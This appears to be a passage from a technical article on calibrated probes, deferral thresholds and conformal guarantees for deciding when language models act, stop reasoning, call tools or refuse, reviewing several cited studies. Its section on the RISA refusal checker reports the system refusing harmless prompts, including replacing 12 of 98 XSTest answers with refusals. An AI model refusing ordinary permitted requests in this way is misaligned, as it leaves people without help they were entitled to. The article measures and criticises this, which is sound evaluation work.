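A wrong probability matters only if it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold t. When it does, the expected cost rises by (F + M) × |q − t|. For example, a probe might give a 5 per cent chance of deletion to prompts that lead to one 20 per cent of the time. Carrying on would cost £1.80 per prompt on average and pausing £0.80, so the error costs £1 per prompt. A prediction of 60 per cent would be further from the truth, but the agent would rightly pause, so the error would cost nothing.

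Balanced class weights can make the agent pause when carrying on would cost less. At a base rate of 10 per cent, they multiply the predicted odds by 9, so a threshold of 0.1 on the probe's output pauses the agent whenever the true risk exceeds about 1.2 per cent. At a true risk of 2 per cent, each pause costs £0.80 more than carrying on.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a similar threshold for a language model that either acts on its own prediction or hands the case to a person. A handover incurs a loss of c_l whether or not the prediction was right, and acting on a wrong prediction incurs a loss of c_w. The model should act only if the probability that its prediction is correct is at least 1 − c_l/c_w, which is 75 per cent when c_w is four times c_l. They also prove that a constant bias in the estimate of this probability, in either direction, raises the expected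 loss.

Language models don't reliably apply such a threshold themselves. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy at which each of eight models hands over half of its cases. It was about 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 91 per cent for GPT-5-nano. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B to write out the cost comparison made its choices almost perfect when the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be. Without that information, the model filled in a made-up figure, and at a cost ratio of four it chose correctly only 48 to 68 per cent of the time. The fine-tuned model could do the arithmetic but still needed a reliable probability, which a calibrated probe might supply.

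### Deferral

A probe can also replace a run of the model. When the probe is confident, the system returns the probe's prediction. Otherwise it defers, which means using the compute to run the model as usual. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes the classic version, Chow's rule, under which the system answers only if the top probability exceeds a threshold set by a fixed penalty for abstaining.

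The two numbers to watch are coverage, which is the share of cases on which the probe answers, and the probe's accuracy on those cases. Ashok and May call this accuracy "consistency" because they compare the forecast with what the model goes on to do, not with the right answer.

A threshold calculated from how bad each kind of error is works only if the probe's probabilities are accurate. The alternative is to choose the threshold based on the probe's errors on held-out cases.

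### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen frequency. For a probe that predicts calculator calls, the split version works as follows:

1. Train the probe, and set aside n calibration prompts that it didn't train on.
2. Run the model on each calibration prompt. The prompt's score is 1 minus the probability that the probe gave to what the model did. A forecast of 0.8 for a call scores 0.2 if the model makes the call and 0.8 if it doesn't.
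3. Choose an error rate α and sort the scores from lowest to highest. Let q̂ be the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new prompt, put every outcome with a probability of at least 1 − q̂ into the set.

With 99 calibration prompts and α = 0.1, q̂ is the 90th lowest score. If q̂ is 0.35, an outcome needs a probability of at least 0.65 to enter the set. A forecast of 0.8 for a call then gives a set containing only "call", while a forecast of 0.6 gives an empty set because neither outcome reaches 0.65. If q̂ is 0.7, an outcome needs a probability of only 0.3, so the 0.6 forecast gives a set with both outcomes.

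The set contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α if the calibration prompts and the new prompt are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from the same population meet this condition. In the example, the new prompt's score is then equally likely to take any of 100 positions when the scores are ranked, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the probe is poor or uncalibrated, but a poor probe produces many unhelpful sets that contain both outcomes.

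### Skipping the chain of thought

Ashok and May used deferral to decide when Llama 3.1 8B could skip its explanation. Their 27 datasets covered multiple-choice questions, sentiment, topics, fact-checking and toxic comments. They used validation data to set a threshold for the probe's top probability, aiming for 90 per cent consistency.

The saving averaged 65 per cent but was only 4.7 per cent on the worst dataset. The largest loss of accuracy was 1.34 points, and on average accuracy rose by 0.46 points. The probe can mispredict the model up to a tenth of the time with so little loss because most of these tasks have two possible answers, so when the model would have been wrong, a wrong prediction of its answer is right. For example, if the probe's mistakes turn 4 per cent of all answers from right to wrong and 3 per cent from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only one point. Ashok and May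 found that the probe tends to mispredict the model on questions the model gets wrong.

The only baseline was having the model write the full explanation. Having it answer every question immediately would avoid nearly all of the generation, so comparing the method with immediate answers would show how much the probe adds.

They also forecast abstention. The model reasoned about each question or request and then either answered or declined. Consistency was above 90 per cent on all three datasets, but coverage varied widely:

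| Dataset | Content | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| KnownUnknown | Answerable and unanswerable questions | 15% |
| SelfAware | Answerable and unanswerable questions | 44% |
| WildJailbreak | Malicious and harmless requests | 83% |

Whether 90 per cent is a good result depends on the base rate among the confident cases. If the model answers nine in ten of them, always predicting an answer would also be right 90 per cent of the time. Predicting whether a reply would break a required JSON format was harder. Consistency fell as low as 84 per cent, and the system deferred every time on one of three datasets.

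### Does the conformal guarantee apply?

Ashok and May state the conformal guarantee and write that their probes predict only when it holds. But they don't use the conformal formula to set their threshold. They take the lowest threshold at which at least 90 per cent of the confident validation forecasts are right, and defer on everything if no threshold achieves this. They also use α for the target accuracy, which they set to 0.9, whereas α in the conformal formula is the error rate, so the same setting there would guarantee only 10 per cent accuracy.

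The conformal guarantee is an average over all cases, including those on which the probe would defer. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, show that it can therefore ensure little about accuracy on confident cases. With two classes, a method can reach 90 per cent coverage of the true outcome by giving a correct single answer in 80 per cent of cases, a wrong one in 10 per cent and a set containing both classes in 10 per cent. Its single answers are then right 89 per cent of the time. It can also reach 90 per cent coverage by giving a set containing both classes in 90 per cent of cases and a wrong single answer in the rest, so that its single answers are never right.

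Confident cases are usually more accurate than average, as Mehrtens and colleagues found for skin images, but that comes from the classifier's ranking, not the conformal procedure. The average guarantee is enough in one situation, when no set contains more than one outcome. Empty sets count as errors, so the single answers must then be right at least 90 per cent of the time. But the probe must also be right on about 90 per cent of all cases, which leaves little reason to defer.

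*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) restores the guarantee by computing the quantile from selected cases only. Ashok and May's rule also uses only the selected cases, so it targets the right quantity, but it makes no allowance for chance. With 20 confident validation cases, a threshold whose true consistency is 80 per cent will still get 18 or more right about a fifth of the time, and searching for the lowest threshold that passes makes a chance pass more likely. With 200 confident cases, a single threshold that poor would almost never pass. The problem is therefore worst where coverage is low, and the 84 per cent on JSON formats may be an example.

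*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives an algorithm with a proper guarantee. It replaces the observed error rate among accepted cases with an upper confidence bound from the binomial distribution, and divides the allowed chance of failure among the thresholds it tries. For a single threshold fixed in advance, 95 per cent confidence that accuracy is at least 90 per cent requires no more than 12 errors in 200 accepted cases. At least 29 accepted cases are needed even if none are errors. Applying this bound to Ashok and May's probes would lower their coverage somewhat, but would justify the word "guarantee" for new cases from the same population.

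### Stopping partway through the reasoning

A system can also stop a model's reasoning once its answer looks final. Boppana et al. and Zhang et al. used probes to do this and saved tokens. Lugoloobi et al. used forecasts of success to route problems between models.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give an example in which Qwen3-32B works out someone's age. They interrupted its 1,060 tokens of reasoning at seven points and asked for an answer each time:

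| Tokens of reasoning | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The correct answer is 109, so stopping at 512 tokens halves the tokens used, while stopping at 256 loses a question the model would have got right. The main stopping rule is a small classifier that uses these provisional answers and their probabilities, not hidden states. Its threshold limits the share of all questions lost in this way, so the target is a form of correctness. Learn-then-Test sets this threshold by keeping only the settings for which calibration data rule out, with a chosen confidence, a share above the limit. An average over all questions is the right guarantee here because every lost question counts equally.

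With the limit at 5 per cent, the learned rule saved 22.7 per cent of tokens on average over 15 combinations of model and task. Cutting off reasoning at the same length for every question, certified in the same way, saved 20.5 per cent. The learned rule did much better than this fixed cutoff on some mathematics problems but worse on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Studies that compare early stopping only with full reasoning can therefore make a learned rule look more useful than it is.

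*Conformal Thinking* (2026) adds another threshold, at which the model gives up on a question it is unlikely to solve within its budget.

### Steering tool use and correcting refusals

Sun and colleagues used their probe for tool need to influence whether a model calls a tool. If the predicted probability that a task needs a tool is below a threshold, the system starts the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it starts the reply with a sentence saying that a tool is needed. The model then writes the rest of the reply, which can still go against that sentence. At a threshold of 0.5, they report 38 per cent fewer tool calls and a loss of 1.7 points of accuracy on average over six models. Accuracy fell by 9.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B but rose by 5.2 for Llama 3.3 70B. The added sentence had little effect on the larger Llama, whose number of calls barely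 changed with the threshold until the researchers forced the format of the reply.

Their experiments also show why calibration matters for a fixed threshold. They applied temperature scaling to the probe at three settings and counted the calls Qwen3-1.7B made on 2,250 tasks:

| Temperature | Calls, threshold 0.5 | Calls, threshold 0.9 | Accuracy, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,128 | 1,178 | 77.4% |
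| 2 | 2,128 | 293 | 47.9% |
| 3 | 2,139 | 165 | 42.8% |

The small differences at a threshold of 0.5 are noise, because temperature scaling can't change those decisions. At a threshold of 0.9, the same probe makes anywhere from 165 to 1,178 calls, depending on the temperature. Sun and colleagues used a temperature of 2 because it gave a good range of trade-offs. To derive the threshold from costs, a user would first have to fit the temperature to outcomes.

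Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, built a checker that predicts whether a prompt should be refused and acts only if the model's first response conflicts with that prediction. It uses fixed rules for the obvious prompts and a linear probe for the rest. They fitted Platt scaling on 175 prompts and used another 175 to set two thresholds, one for replacing an answer with a refusal and one for asking the model to reconsider a refusal.

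Each threshold has its own conformal guarantee, for one class of prompt. The refusal threshold lies just above the third-highest score among at most 75 harmless calibration prompts, so a new harmless prompt should exceed it no more than about 4 per cent of the time. Because the guarantee applies within a class, it still holds if the share of harmful prompts changes, which a guarantee averaged over all prompts might not, but it no longer holds if the harmless prompts themselves change. On the evaluation datasets, 9 per cent of harmless prompts had a probe score above 0.70, the refusal threshold for Qwen3-4B. Comparing this with the 4 per cent limit is rough because the guarantee covers the rules and the probe together, but a calibration set this small would produce such a high rate by chance only about 3 per cent of the time.

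The checker still increased refusals of harmful prompts for all three models tested, in one case from 50 to 94 per cent. Its effect on harmless prompts was mixed.

### What happens on a new dataset

When the data change, a deferral system can become less confident, which lowers its coverage, or stay confident and make more errors. Lower coverage wastes compute but does little other harm, because the model runs as usual.

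Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, report what looks like the safer kind of failure. Their hidden-state probes, which decide when to stop reasoning, preserved the model's performance while saving up to 60 per cent of reasoning tokens on familiar data and up to 20 per cent on unfamiliar data. Ashok and May's results were closer to the other kind. They tested probes on multiple-choice and sentiment datasets, training and calibrating each probe on all the other datasets for the same task. Savings averaged 81 per cent, so the probes clearly didn't defer on most of the unfamiliar data, and accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points, more than the worst loss on familiar data. Savings were higher than the 65 per cent average on familiar data, but this may partly reflect the choice of datasets, because that average covers five tasks and the 81 per cent covers only two.

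A formal guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it assumes that calibration and test cases are exchangeable, and cases from different datasets aren't. When Dong and colleagues calibrated a stopping rule on one benchmark and used it on another, the loss exceeded the 5 per cent limit in 18 of 44 benchmark pairs. Recalibrating on the new benchmark brought the loss below the limit in every pair. Mehrtens and colleagues likewise restored coverage on tissue images from other clinics by using 1,000 new calibration images.

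Coverage is easy to monitor because measuring it requires no labels. If a probe normally answers 40 per cent of requests, the share it answers in a batch of 1,000 has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a fall to 30 per cent would be obvious. An unexplained rise is as important to investigate as a fall.

Confident errors are harder to notice because once the system has skipped the model's run, nobody knows what the model would have done. The model does run on deferred cases, but the probe was unsure about those, so they are little guide to its accuracy when it is confident. An audit can check this accuracy by running the model anyway on a random sample of confident cases. If the probe answers 65 per cent of requests and the audit takes one in 50 of those, the model has to run on an extra 1.3 per cent of requests. After 400 audited cases, a consistency of 90 per cent has a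 standard error of 1.5 percentage points. A rule that limits lost correct answers also needs an answer key for the audited cases. Dong and colleagues recommend a periodic audit of this kind on a labelled sample of traffic.

Chang and colleagues try to make their probe defer when it would otherwise be confidently wrong. It abstains if a prompt's hidden state is further from the training data than those of 99 per cent of calibration prompts. This test can't catch a misleading prompt whose hidden state is close to the training data. The probe for Llama 3.2 3B abstained on 4 per cent of the harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark that includes innocent questions with alarming words, but it still replaced 12 of the model's 98 answers with refusals.

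An operator can also use the audited cases to repair the system. Counting each one 50 times and adding the deferred cases gives an estimate for all traffic, which the operator can use to recompute the calibration error and choose a new threshold. If no threshold reaches the target accuracy at a useful coverage, the probe needs retraining.
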